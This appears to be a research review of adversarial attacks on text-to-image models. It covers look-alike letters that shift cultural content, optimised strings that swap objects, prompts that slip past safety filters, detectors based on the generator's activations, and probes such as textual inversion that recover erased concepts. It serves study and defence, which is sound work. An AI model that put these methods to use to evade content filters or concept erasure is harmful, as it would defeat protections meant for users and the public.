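The most convincing evidence comes from changing the encoder alone. Struppek and colleagues trained a copy of Stable Diffusion's encoder to give a prompt with a look-alike letter the same vector as the ordinary prompt, while keeping its vectors for other prompts the same. After 500 training steps, nearly all of the cultural shift was gone for the five look-alikes used in training. Image quality hardly changed, with FID going from 17.05 to 17.22. The unchanged generative backbone could presumably still draw Athens, but the look-alike letter no longer made it do so.

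A stereotype can be harmful in itself, and the user may have no way of noticing what caused it. Struppek and colleagues warn that someone who supplies a prompt-writing tool could insert look-alike letters to produce racist pictures. But they also suggest that users could add a letter from their own script to get pictures closer to their own culture, since these models favour Western and especially American imagery by default.

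### Turning a horse into a swan

An automated search can do more than a person inventing words. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for short strings that replace one object in a picture with another. Their program adds five tokens to the end of a prompt and adjusts them to move the text embedding away from the original prompt and towards one that names the other object. This resembles SAGE's search for an added vector that matches no real word, but the result here must be text anyone could type.

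They tried 100 hand-written swaps on Stable Diffusion 2.1, running ten searches for each. They made five pictures from each string and counted the string as a success if an automated judge rated at least three as matching the target. The judge agreed with people on 86% of a sample of 200. Overall, 26.4% of the strings succeeded.

Success depended heavily on the direction of the swap. Turning the swan in "A swan swimming in a lake" into a horse failed in all ten attempts, but turning the horse into a swan succeeded in nine. A human dancing in the rain became a robot 60% of the time, while the robot never became a human. Some swaps worked fairly well both ways, such as a man and a woman reading in a library (70% and 50%), but swapping a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed both ways.

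The strings had some meaning, since Shahgir and colleagues found that the search tended to include the target's name. When they blocked that word, the search used synonyms or split the word into fragments. A reader who saw a second object named at the end of a prompt might well expect it to appear in the picture, though probably not to replace the first one. But the swaps do not work equally well in both directions, as they should if naming the target were enough, so something else must explain the difference.

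### Three possible reasons for the difference

Shahgir and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is that some targets are simply hard to draw. The base success rate measures how often the model draws the target when the prompt asks for it plainly, without an added string:

base success rate = pictures that match the target ÷ pictures attempted

They made 64 pictures of each target to calculate it. If the model can rarely draw a dragon guarding a treasure, even a perfect string will usually fail to produce one.

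Another explanation is that the swap works better when the target makes a more natural sentence, as a swan in a lake does compared with a horse. They measured naturalness by perplexity, using a language model, text-davinci-003, to estimate the probability of each token given the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of the logarithms of the n probabilities)

If each token in a sentence had a probability of one in 20, the sentence would have a perplexity of 20. The factor Δ1 is the difference in perplexity between the target sentence and the original.

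The last factor concerns what the model tends towards when nobody names an object. The researchers replaced the object with a blank padding token, as in "A ___ swimming in a lake", and used the resulting text embedding as a baseline. They then compared how far the two sentences are from it:

Δ2 = distance from target to baseline − distance from original to baseline

A negative Δ2 means that the target is closer to the baseline. If the target's distance were 0.10 and the original's 0.15, for example, Δ2 would be −0.05. (The printed formula uses the symbol that stands for similarity elsewhere in the paper, which would reverse the sign. The factor's name, "Baseline Distance Difference", and the published examples only make sense if it means distance.)

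Naturalness was useless for predicting the success rate. The correlation between them was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect match. The base success rate had a weak correlation of 0.28, and Δ2 had a moderate one of −0.39. Swaps with a negative Δ2 succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 12% for the others.

The two useful factors did better together. In the results below, the model counts as drawing the target reliably if it succeeded in at least 90% of the plain attempts. The second set contains 1,000 swaps that a program generated from the captions of a public photo collection.

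| Draws the target reliably | Target closer to baseline | Success, hand-written swaps | Success, generated swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| Yes | No | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| No | Yes | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| No | No | 4.7% | 8.7% |

These predictors are useful but far from precise, since 40% of attempts failed even in the most favourable group of hand-written swaps. The gap is also much smaller for the generated swaps. Some of those are poor tests because the two sentences describe nearly the same picture, such as a herd of zebras and images of zebras. On this larger set, the base success rate predicts success better than Δ2 does. Averaged over the relevant rows, attempts succeeded 28% of the time for targets the model draws reliably and 11% for the rest. When targets are grouped by Δ2 instead, the rates were 23% for those closer to the baseline and 14% for those further from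 it.

Δ2 is more informative about the cause than the base success rate, which mostly reflects a limit that would affect any prompt. Δ2 comes entirely from the text encoder's vectors, before the model has drawn anything, and it does not always match what a person would expect. For an aquarium, the model was biased towards a turtle over a fish. Added strings turned a fish into a turtle 90% of the time but never a turtle into a fish, and Shahgir and colleagues don't know why.

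Strings made for Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not work on version 1.4, strings made for 1.4 did not work on 2.1, and neither worked on DALL-E 3. The two versions of Stable Diffusion use different CLIP encoders, and version 2.1's is considerably larger. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to training data because they take the encoders to have the same design and size, but the size difference could also contribute.

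### From the input to the picture

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) started with 100 harmless prompts and searched for words that would make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw one of ten other things, including a rooster, a pizza, a tractor and a warplane. Their program could not use the target's name or the words closest in meaning to it. They then followed the successful strings through each stage of the model.

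Many of the successful input words were indirectly connected to the target. "Pollo" is Spanish for chicken, "spitfire" is the name of a British fighter aircraft, and "deere" is part of the name of a company that makes tractors. The search found these connections using only CLIP's vectors.

To test the text encoder's role, the researchers used CLIP to classify the text of each altered prompt before generating any pictures. Averaged over strings of one to five words, 66.9% of the prompts that CLIP assigned to the target category produced the target in a set of ten pictures, compared with 21.8% of all altered prompts. How the encoder represents a prompt therefore matters a great deal, but about a third of the prompts that CLIP associated with the target still failed to produce it.

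This result is partly circular because the search used CLIP to choose the strings and the evaluation also used a CLIP model to check whether the pictures showed the target. An error that the models share could make the connection look stronger than it is.

The last stage is the generative backbone. Zhang, Wang and Liu examined its first attention map, which shows how strongly each region of the initial noise responds to the prompt in the first part of the first denoising step. For successful prompts with one added word, they could recognise the category of the finished picture from this map in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the target usually starts to form immediately rather than emerging later by accident. It fits Du and colleagues' finding that an object that forms early can take over the outline of a picture.

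This evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it look. Only 4.8% of the one-word additions succeeded, so the researchers probably examined around 50 prompts. They give no figure for prompts that failed. If the target's outline were also visible in many of the failed prompts' maps, the map would be a poor guide to what the model eventually draws.

### Misreading, exploitation or a coded request

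The model arguably misreads all of these strings. It learned associations that are useful elsewhere, between Greek letters and Greece or between "deere" and tractors, and applied them where an ordinary reader would not. That meets the definition of prompt misinterpretation and implies that a better encoder would help. The retrained encoder and the one trained on a hundred languages both provide direct evidence that a better encoder helps with look-alike letters.

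The case for latent exploitation depends on how the attacker chose the string. Shahgir and colleagues' program chooses strings only by comparing vectors, so using it with a violent target instead of a swan would be latent exploitation. Two findings support this reading. Δ2, which is based on distances between vectors, helped to predict success, while the naturalness of the sentence did not. The strings also failed on models with other encoders.

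Millière's mixed-language words are built from pieces the writer picks for their meaning, and the model draws what the writer meant, so neither "misread prompt" nor "exploited latent structure" describes them very well. If the subject were harmful, the model would be doing something close to complying with a coded request, and a word filter that let the prompt through would have misread it, not the model.

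Look-alike letters can belong to either category, depending on the user's intent. If a user pastes in a Greek A without noticing and gets a picture of Athens, the model has misread the prompt. Someone who plants the letter to produce a racist stereotype is exploiting latent structure, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, but experiments could settle the rest. For example, researchers could show the strings to people who know the relevant languages and subjects and ask what picture they expect. Millière thinks such readers could often work out his invented words. If they could also guess the target of the strings found by search, the model would be responding to a meaning that most readers miss.

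Researchers could also replace a fragment with another of the same meaning, such as a different tractor maker for "deere". If the image still showed a tractor, the fragment's meaning would be the cause. If only the original fragment worked, the cause would more likely be a peculiarity of its vector. Testing each string on a separately trained encoder would also help distinguish these causes, because word meanings carry over between encoders much better than exact vector positions do.

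The most useful test for a developer would be to improve the encoder and then search for adversarial strings again. If new strings became much harder to find, misreading would have been the main problem. If the search program soon found others, the weakness would lie in how the encoder represents text in general, and correcting particular strings would achieve little. Struppek and colleagues report the effect of their retraining only for the five letters they trained on, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

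Shahgir and colleagues' strings often contain the target's name or a synonym, yet they stop working on another encoder that should also capture the meaning of those words. Meaning probably contributes to their effect, but the exact combination of tokens must matter too.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and the recent evidence is patchy. Fraser's 2026 study used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and he says he doesn't know whether the effect extends to newer designs. The default images of Simonen and colleagues come from a more recent model, Midjourney 6.1, but they mostly show what happens when a model fails to recognise a string.

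Small spelling changes still affected SDXL in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025). The researchers changed one or more characters in a caption to move its embedding as far as possible, then compared SDXL's usual text encoders with ones trained to withstand such changes. Pictures made with the specially trained encoders stayed significantly closer to the original caption. The changes could push a picture away from its caption but weren't chosen to produce a particular object, so this is a milder test than turning a horse into a swan.

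*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) covers a wider range of models, including FLUX-1.1-Pro. After the image descriptions were altered in various ways, most models produced images that matched the original descriptions slightly less well, while some produced images that matched equally well or better. A model that withstands such alterations may still be vulnerable to a string that a program has fitted to its encoder.

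Training on more languages should weaken the link between a single letter and a culture, as it did for the multilingual version of CLIP. But mixed-language words may become more effective. Millière found words that worked on DALL-E 2 but not on the smaller DALL-E mini, and apparently none that worked only on DALL-E mini. He suspected that larger models learn stronger associations between word fragments and pictures. A model also trained on the languages involved could link such a word to its intended meaning.

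## Adversarial prompts that filters miss and the generator recognises

A text filter sometimes passes a prompt as harmless, and the generator then produces the kind of image the filter was meant to block. The filter may have misclassified a prompt that the generator processed like any other request for nudity or violence. Or the prompt may have had little recognisable meaning for either system at first, and the harmful content emerged only as the generator formed the image.

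To tell these apart, researchers have to examine the generative backbone while it is producing an image. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simple detector based on the backbone's activity early in generation. It flagged more than 90% of the unsafe prompts in their tests, although they had fitted it without any adversarial prompts.

### Measuring the difference that a prompt makes

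Classifier-free guidance makes the measurement cheap, because the backbone already runs both with and without the prompt at every step. Guidance uses only the two noise predictions that come out at the end. Li and colleagues read the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way, at one layer partway through. They then subtract:

contrast = activations with prompt − activations without prompt

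The layer has many channels, and each has a value at every position in the picture. For each channel, the program reduces the contrast to two numbers:

mean = sum of the differences ÷ number of positions

root mean square = square root of (sum of the squared differences ÷ number of positions)

Suppose a channel's differences at four positions are 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4. Their mean is 0, the same as if the prompt had no effect, but their root mean square is 0.4 because the prompt strongly raised the channel in some places and lowered it in others. The detector caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts using both measures, compared with 85.9% using the mean alone and 82.6% using the root mean square alone.

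The program takes these readings at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, which gives six numbers per channel. It compresses the full set to 128 numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a risk score. This linear detector is about the simplest kind, and more complicated ones did no better overall.

Li and colleagues built a separate detector for each generator and each of two concepts, nudity and violence. They set the weights using 144 ordinary examples of the concept and 256 benign examples, without using attack prompts, images made from them, or information about which attacks work. If the detector flags an attack, the backbone's response must therefore resemble its response to the ordinary examples, at least in the respects the detector measures.

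The score still needs a threshold. The program compares each new score with those of another 200 benign prompts:

rank value = (1 + number of benign prompts that score at least as high) ÷ 201

The detector stops generation if this value is 0.075 or less, which means that at most 14 of the 200 benign prompts scored at least as high. If new benign prompts resemble those 200, the rule should flag no more than 7.5% of them on average. The full detector flagged 4.2%, but a version that used only step 5 flagged 15.9%, so the new benign prompts probably differed somewhat from the original 200.

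### Detection with equal false alarms

Any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, so Li and colleagues set each one to flag 5% of 300 benign prompts and then counted how many unsafe prompts it caught. They used five generators and eight collections of prompts, six about nudity and two about violence. Some prompts came from real users, including those in I2P, while others contained euphemisms or strings that a program had fitted to a harmful embedding.

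Three of the rival detectors also work during generation. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) uses the predicted noise. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) uses the backbone's features, and DAG uses maps of the attention between the picture and a harmful concept.

The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each detector caught, with nudity and violence counting equally.

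| Detector | What it reads | Caught, across five generators |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Words of the prompt | 25.0% |
| GuardT2I | Text embedding, turned back into words | 39.9–41.8% |
| Latent Guard | Text embedding | 40.3–42.8% |
| DAG | Attention maps | 42.7–60.0% |
| *Seeing It Before It Happens* | Predicted noise | 75.9–90.8% |
| Wukong | Backbone features | 76.2–86.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Contrast with and without prompt | 92.4–95.8% |

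The text classifier has a single score because its output doesn't depend on the generator. DAG's results show that access to the generator does not guarantee good detection. The new detector was also weaker in some cases, catching only 78.4% of one collection of attacks on nudity safeguards when the generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Holding the rate of false alarms equal greatly affects the results. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same text classifier and GuardT2I at their default settings, and each caught more than half of every collection. The text classifier caught 98% of the sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a collection of optimised strings, but only 26% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts in Li and colleagues' comparison. The default settings catch more because they also refuse many harmless prompts, about 29–35% for the text classifier and 48–73% for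 GuardT2I. The filters' scores therefore carry some information about these attacks, but not enough to separate them from ordinary requests.

### What the filter gets wrong

The generator probably represents many adversarial prompts much as it represents plain requests, while the text filter misreads them. The text classifier learned from 14,317 Reddit posts, which are a poor guide to how an image model will interpret an odd string.

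The text embedding may still contain the harmful meaning of prompts that these filters miss. GuardT2I and Latent Guard both use the embedding and catch only about 40% of adversarial prompts, but Qi and colleagues did far better with the same kind of input. CLIP adds a marker at the end of each prompt, and the marker's vector can summarise all the tokens before it. Qi and colleagues trained a small network on these vectors. It missed between 0.01% and 5.48% of the attack prompts, depending on the collection, and flagged less than 1% of harmless captions. The tests included prompts from attack methods that were not in its training data.

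So the encoder passes on enough information to identify most of these attacks, and the weakness of the two embedding-based filters seems to come from a fault in how they process the embedding.

Qi and colleagues' network may partly recognise strange text instead of harmful meaning. They trained it on about 80% of a set of 19,860 prompts, which included 2,000 strings produced by an automated attack. They compared groups of prompts using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two groups of vectors have the same distribution. Prompts that hide harm in innocent wording were 0.496 from the harmless captions. The attack strings were 0.993 from the captions and 1.000 from the harmful prompts in ordinary wording. If the strings stood out because they were harmful, we would expect them to be closer to the other harmful prompts than to the captions.

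Li and colleagues' detector is less open to this objection because it was trained without attack strings. But an unusual prompt could still produce unusual activations that fall on the risky side. Both studies measured false alarms on readable prompts, so a useful control would be harmless nonsense, such as Millière's invented words for birds or the strings that change an image of a horse into one of a swan. If the detector flagged only the harmful strings, strangeness could not explain the result.

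Shahgir and colleagues' strings stopped working on a model with a different encoder. Yet Li and colleagues' detectors flagged 99% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts on Z-Image, which encodes text with a language model instead of CLIP. The strings may contain fragments of sexual words that any good encoder would pick up. But they would also be unusual input for any encoder, so the same doubt applies to this result.

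Even if the detector does respond to harmful meaning, a high score doesn't show how the prompt led to the harmful concept. When a euphemism produces nudity that a human reader would have expected, the image matches the prompt's meaning and only the filter has misread it. A string that a program found by searching through embeddings is a case of latent exploitation. The detector would probably also flag some prompts that the generator simply misreads. If Stable Diffusion treats "Japanese" as a sexual term, for example, its activations may well resemble those for a nude figure.

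### Many kinds of harm, no single direction

A working linear detector may suggest that harm is a direction in the model's internal space, which a developer could find once and remove from every prompt. Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, base part of their defence on the idea that safe and unsafe prompts are linearly separable in CLIP's embedding space, so that a flat boundary can divide them. They cite this as known and don't measure it.

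Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured it and found that the boundary exists but the single direction does not. They collected 30 terms for each of seven kinds of harm and embedded them with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. A linear classifier correctly flagged 94.5% of harmful terms outside its training set and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms.

They then calculated the effective rank of the harmful terms, which is roughly the number of directions needed to describe how they vary:

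effective rank = exp(−sum of p × log p)

Here p is the share of the variation along each direction. If the terms varied equally along ten directions and no others, the effective rank would be 10. The effective rank was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all 210 terms together. It can't exceed the number of terms, and 187 is close to that limit, so harmful terms have little in common beyond being on the same side of a boundary.

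The harmful categories don't share much with each other either. On a scale where 1 means that two categories vary along the same directions, pairs of harmful categories averaged 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds, which are related. Directions that Park and colleagues derived from six kinds of harm also covered the seventh much less well.

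A developer could cover more kinds of harm by removing more directions, but some of those directions also represent harmless meanings. The linear classifier wrongly flagged 27.0% of terms from subjects such as combat sports, military history and emergency medicine. Removing the harmful directions also distorted these terms more than it distorted general harmless ones, and removing more directions increased the damage.

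This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who fitted separate detectors for nudity and violence and so did not need a direction common to both. Their detector also handled harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fairly well. It wrongly flagged 5.3% of 1,600 such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 38.4% for the text classifier. But the test somewhat favoured their detector, because they had first adapted it using 200 prompts of the same kind, while the text classifier ran as released.

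Park and colleagues studied only the text encoder. Different harms might lie closer together inside the backbone. Running the nudity detector on violent prompts would be a simple way to test this.

### Flagged prompts that give harmless pictures

A detector can pick up a feature of a model's activations that has no effect on the image. Li and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because the researchers counted every prompt in an unsafe collection as unsafe, regardless of what image the generator produced. They did this deliberately because they want to stop risky inputs whether or not an attack would have worked.

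A fair number of the prompts that Li and colleagues' detector flagged would probably have produced harmless pictures. The detector flagged 100% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, but Park and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity 79.7% of the time on an unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 69.6% of the time on SDXL. The two groups may have used different selections from the collection, but the backbone can apparently represent a harmful concept without drawing it.

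Liu, Zhang and Long instead generated a picture from each prompt with a particular seed, had a vision-language model label it, and checked whether each detector could identify the cases where the picture was unsafe. This is harder for a text filter, which produces one result per prompt even though the seed can change whether the picture is unsafe. When they made ten pictures from each I2P prompt, 83% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe picture, but only 32% of all the pictures were unsafe.

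AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unsafe case above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. On I2P, the best text-only detector had an AUC of 0.82 and Wukong had 0.88. On three collections of attack prompts, the text-based detectors scored between 0.18 and 0.65, while Wukong scored between 0.83 and 0.92. Reading the generator therefore helped most with prompts designed to mislead a text filter.

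The lowest of these scores are hard to interpret. A simple list of banned words has an AUC of 0.18, which means it usually ranks the cases the wrong way round. Liu, Zhang and Long attribute this to the absence of banned words in the prompts, but a list that never finds a match should score about 0.5.

### Removing the signal

The best evidence that the signal matters comes from removing it and checking whether the harmful images disappear. Tan and colleagues did this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in both the text embedding and the backbone. For the backbone, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only by an added harmful word, such as "a woman" with and without "naked". They averaged the differences in the cross-attention features to get a direction for each kind of harm, then subtracted the part of the features along that direction during generation.

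The table shows how far each intervention reduced the number of unsafe pictures. MMA-Diffusion and P4D are collections of optimised attack prompts.

| Prompts | Text embedding only | Backbone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 80.0% | 74.0% | 94.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 55.6% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| P4D | 27.0% | 68.8% | 86.7% |

Tan and colleagues derived the directions from plain prompts, yet removing them from the backbone prevented most of the harmful pictures that the attack prompts would have produced. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion better than detection alone can, because removing these directions would not stop attack prompts from producing nudity unless the backbone drew it in much the same way for both kinds of prompt.

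The text and backbone interventions worked about equally well on users' prompts, but the backbone intervention was far more effective on attack prompts. It also altered ordinary pictures less, with an FID of 12.66 against the unprotected model's pictures, compared with 19.30 for the text intervention, so its advantage didn't come simply from making a more drastic change.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that the meaning of attack prompts can be detected in the text embedding, not only in the backbone. Their safeguard also has a text part and a backbone part, and 10.0% of attacks succeeded when they switched off the backbone part, compared with 28.9% when they switched off the text part. Each figure is an average over three samples of just 30 prompts, but the gap is large.

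The difference probably comes from which directions each method removes. Tan and colleagues subtract the same set of directions from every prompt and limit the total change to a tenth of the embedding's size. Park and colleagues compare each prompt with matched pairs of harmful and harmless terms, choose at most three relevant kinds of harm, and move only the token vectors that fall on the harmful side. When they removed one pooled set of directions from every prompt, 45.6% of attacks succeeded. So the text embedding of an attack prompt seems to contain the harmful meaning in a form that a safeguard can detect if it uses the directions relevant to that prompt. Park and colleagues detected it using a fixed list of ordinary terms, without training on attack prompts.

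### The first few steps

Li and colleagues' detector already catches 88.4% of unsafe nudity prompts and 85.2% of violent ones at step 5 of 50. The picture still looks like noise to a person at that point, but at each step a program can make a rough estimate of the finished picture by subtracting all the predicted noise at once. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this estimate to check for nudity and other unsafe content partway through generation, and *FlowGuard* (2026) describes detectors that stop generation as soon as such a check fails. Early estimates are blurry, but recognising a nude figure does not require much detail.

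The signal also becomes clearer as it passes through the backbone's layers. On SDXL, Li and colleagues detected 73.6% of nudity prompts using the earliest layer they examined and 97.6% using the middle one. For violence on Z-Image, the figure rose from 42.4% to 95.5%. This comparison is better controlled than the one with text filters because the generator and the method of fitting the detector stay the same. It suggests that the backbone helps turn a prompt into a recognisable harmful scene.

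Liu, Zhang and Long give an example of how early the content can become fixed. They used a prompt for a bloody scene in the first step only, then switched to a harmless prompt about a dog on grass, but the final picture still contained blood. This is a single case, but it resembles Du and colleagues' feather, which took the shape of the salmon that the model had begun to draw.

In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how content moves from the text into the picture in FLUX.1-dev. This model splits the picture into patches and processes them together with the text tokens, so its attention scores show how much each draws on the other. In the first three steps, the patches draw heavily on the text. After that they draw mostly on one another, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the model amplifying harmful content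 already in the picture. The scores are averages over only ten prompts, and they show where information could flow but not what it contains.

An intervention gives firmer evidence. Yang and colleagues stored the model's internal features for nude body parts from two pictures, then looked for patches with similar features during generation. They weakened the matching patches' attention to the text and, in the early steps, added random noise to those patches' features. On 1,039 adversarial prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 43.2% to 9.3%.

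Without the added noise, the share was still 39.4%. Weakening the link to the text therefore did little by itself, perhaps because the harmful content had already reached the patches by the time the program could locate them. When Yang and colleagues added noise through all the steps instead of only the early ones, the share fell to 0.8%, so the model must sometimes be able to restore nudity after an early disruption.

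## Erased concepts that can still be generated

A safeguard that steers image generation has to run for every image, and anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off. Concept erasure is meant to be more permanent because it changes the model's weights. If a developer erases churches from Stable Diffusion and then asks for a church, the model usually draws something else.

When a model with "church" erased draws a picture without a church, the picture doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to draw churches or just no longer uses it when the prompt says "church". A model will draw something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried to distinguish the two possibilities by giving erased models other kinds of input and measuring how often the concept came back.

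### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for concept erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept when the prompt names it, but may still be able to draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model much less likely to draw the concept from any input. If the erased concept is a church, for example, the prompt still guides the model towards a church, but the model can't produce one and draws something similar instead.

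The design of some erasure methods suggests that the model learns to avoid the concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), for example, uses the reversed guidance formula described earlier. In the earlier example, training lowered the prediction for a forbidden prompt to 0.10. Guidance at a scale of 7.5 then gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55 instead of 0.95, so naming the concept now pushes the picture away from it.

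A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the backbone. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) also changes only those layers, using a formula to calculate weights that redirect the concept's name to something else.

Other methods try to destroy the model's ability to generate the concept. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them.

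Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects included churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a freshwater fish), and the styles were those of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. For the objects, the researchers used an image classifier to check whether the erased object was the most likely label for each picture. They scored the styles by CLIP similarity instead, so the percentages below cover only the objects.

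### A new vector for an erased object

The most effective probe was textual inversion, which people normally use to add a new subject to a model, such as their own dog. They supply example pictures and a placeholder word, and a program adjusts the placeholder's vector until the model predicts the noise added to those pictures as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed, so in Stable Diffusion 1.4 only the vector's 768 numbers change.

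When the example pictures showed an object that UCE had erased, recognition rose from 4.4% with a plain prompt to 71.2% with the new vector, close to the original model's rate of about 78%. For objects erased with STEREO, it rose only from 0.0% to 6.3%.

The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased object. The last column instead gives the share in which it recognised other objects that the developer wanted to keep.

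| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | Half-made picture | Added noise | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
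| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Lu and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompt text that would bring the object back. The search succeeded much less often than textual inversion did, recovering the object 26.8% of the time for UCE and 7.2% for RECE. RECE also finds and erases embeddings that would regenerate the concept, which seems to have protected it fairly well against the text search. But textual inversion still recovered the object from RECE 58.2% of the time, so a developer who tested RECE only with text would have greatly overestimated how much it removes.

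### Starting from part of a picture

Two of the probes give the model part of a picture. In one, the researchers covered a square in the middle of a picture of the erased object and had each model fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 69.1% of UCE's results and 63.8% of STEREO's, compared with 77.7% of the original model's.

These rates can overstate how much the models restored, because the classifier used the whole picture and the filled-in square covered only about a fifth of it. A garbage truck is often still recognisable with its middle missing. Lu and colleagues also calculated a fairer measure, the CLIP similarity for the filled-in square alone. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, so STEREO apparently restored much less of the missing part. Task Vector resisted textual inversion about as well as STEREO, but it filled in a recognisable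 *Starry Night* after the researchers had erased Van Gogh's style.

The other probe starts from a partly denoised image. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. When the original model ran 10 steps, the recognition rate for erased objects was 62.1% for UCE and 21.2% for STEREO. STEREO's rate was only 3.2% with 5 steps, but its 10-step rate was higher than on any other probe except the flawed one with the hidden square.

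A half-made picture from the original model is not enough on its own for an erased model to produce the erased object. The original model may already have fixed the object's outline, as in Du and colleagues' salmon and feather. But the erased models all started from the same kind of half-made picture, and the one erased by gradient ascent turned only 3.2% of its pictures into the erased object. The difference between 3.2% and 62.1% must therefore come from the models that finished the pictures.

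### Adding random noise

The last probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the process can leave its usual path. The prompt still names the erased object, but the probe supplies no special vector or part of a picture. If the edit only redirects the denoising path, some of the pictures should still show the object. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the object's name.

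Recognition rose from 4.4% to 21.9% for UCE and from 3.6% to 30.7% for ESD-x. Much of this increase didn't require unusual noise, since a standard sampler that adds an ordinary amount reached 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. For STEREO, the full probe reached only 1.1%, although in individual cases it brought back a church after both textual inversion and the text search had failed.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the erased concept as the edit was made stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent replacement, while the two ESD variants produced more varied images. This fits the proposed mechanisms, because a prompt that still steers towards churches should keep leading to the same neighbouring concept, while one that no longer steers anywhere in particular should give a mixture. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance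 can also give consistent replacements, so this test is weaker than the others.

Removal and avoidance are better understood as tendencies than as separate categories. STEREO behaves like removal when the input is a vector or noise, and somewhat like avoidance when the input is a partly finished image.

### The cost to other concepts

The methods that resist the probes best also most weaken the model's ability to draw unrelated objects. The classifier recognised these objects in about 78% of pictures from the original model, 75.0% from UCE, 52.8% from STEREO and 52.2% from gradient ascent. UCE therefore lowers the recognition rate by only a few points, while STEREO lowers it by about a third.

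The damage also makes the probe results harder to interpret, because a failed picture counts as a successful erasure, much as Leng and colleagues' damaged pictures counted as safe. But the damage STEREO causes is too small to explain its resistance, because its recognition rate after textual inversion was less than a tenth of UCE's.

The side effects of removal are unsurprising. Churches share walls, windows and towers with many other buildings, so a method that makes those features harder to draw will affect more than churches. Lu and colleagues point out that the goal itself is unclear for some concepts. A developer who erases Van Gogh's style has to decide whether to erase Edvard Munch's too.

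### The case for latent exploitation

Erased models provide the strongest evidence for latent exploitation because the other explanations fit poorly. A plain request for the erased object almost always fails, so simple compliance doesn't explain a picture of it. Misreading doesn't explain it either, because the vector found by textual inversion has no wording to misread and was selected only because it led to the object. The weights were the same for both inputs, so the increase for UCE from 4.4% with the plain request to 71.2% with the vector must come from the change of input.

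Learned vectors are stronger evidence of exploited latent structure than the strings that turned a horse into a swan, because many of those strings contained the target's name or a synonym, while a learned vector contains no letters. Better language comprehension would not prevent these images, because the developer has already deliberately broken the link between the word and the picture, and the vector can still produce the picture without that link.

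This argument depends on the concept still being in the weights. If the new input supplied the concept itself, it would not have exploited anything stored in the model.

### Noise that reproduces an erased picture

SAGE had found ordinary noise latents that make an object disappear. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary noise latents could also make an erased object reappear. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and tench.

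Their method, called inversion, runs generation backwards to estimate the noise latent from which the erased model would produce a given picture. The researchers then generated a picture from that latent and compared it with the original. Models from which churches had supposedly been erased closely reproduced pictures of them, and a classifier recognised a church in 96% of the results.

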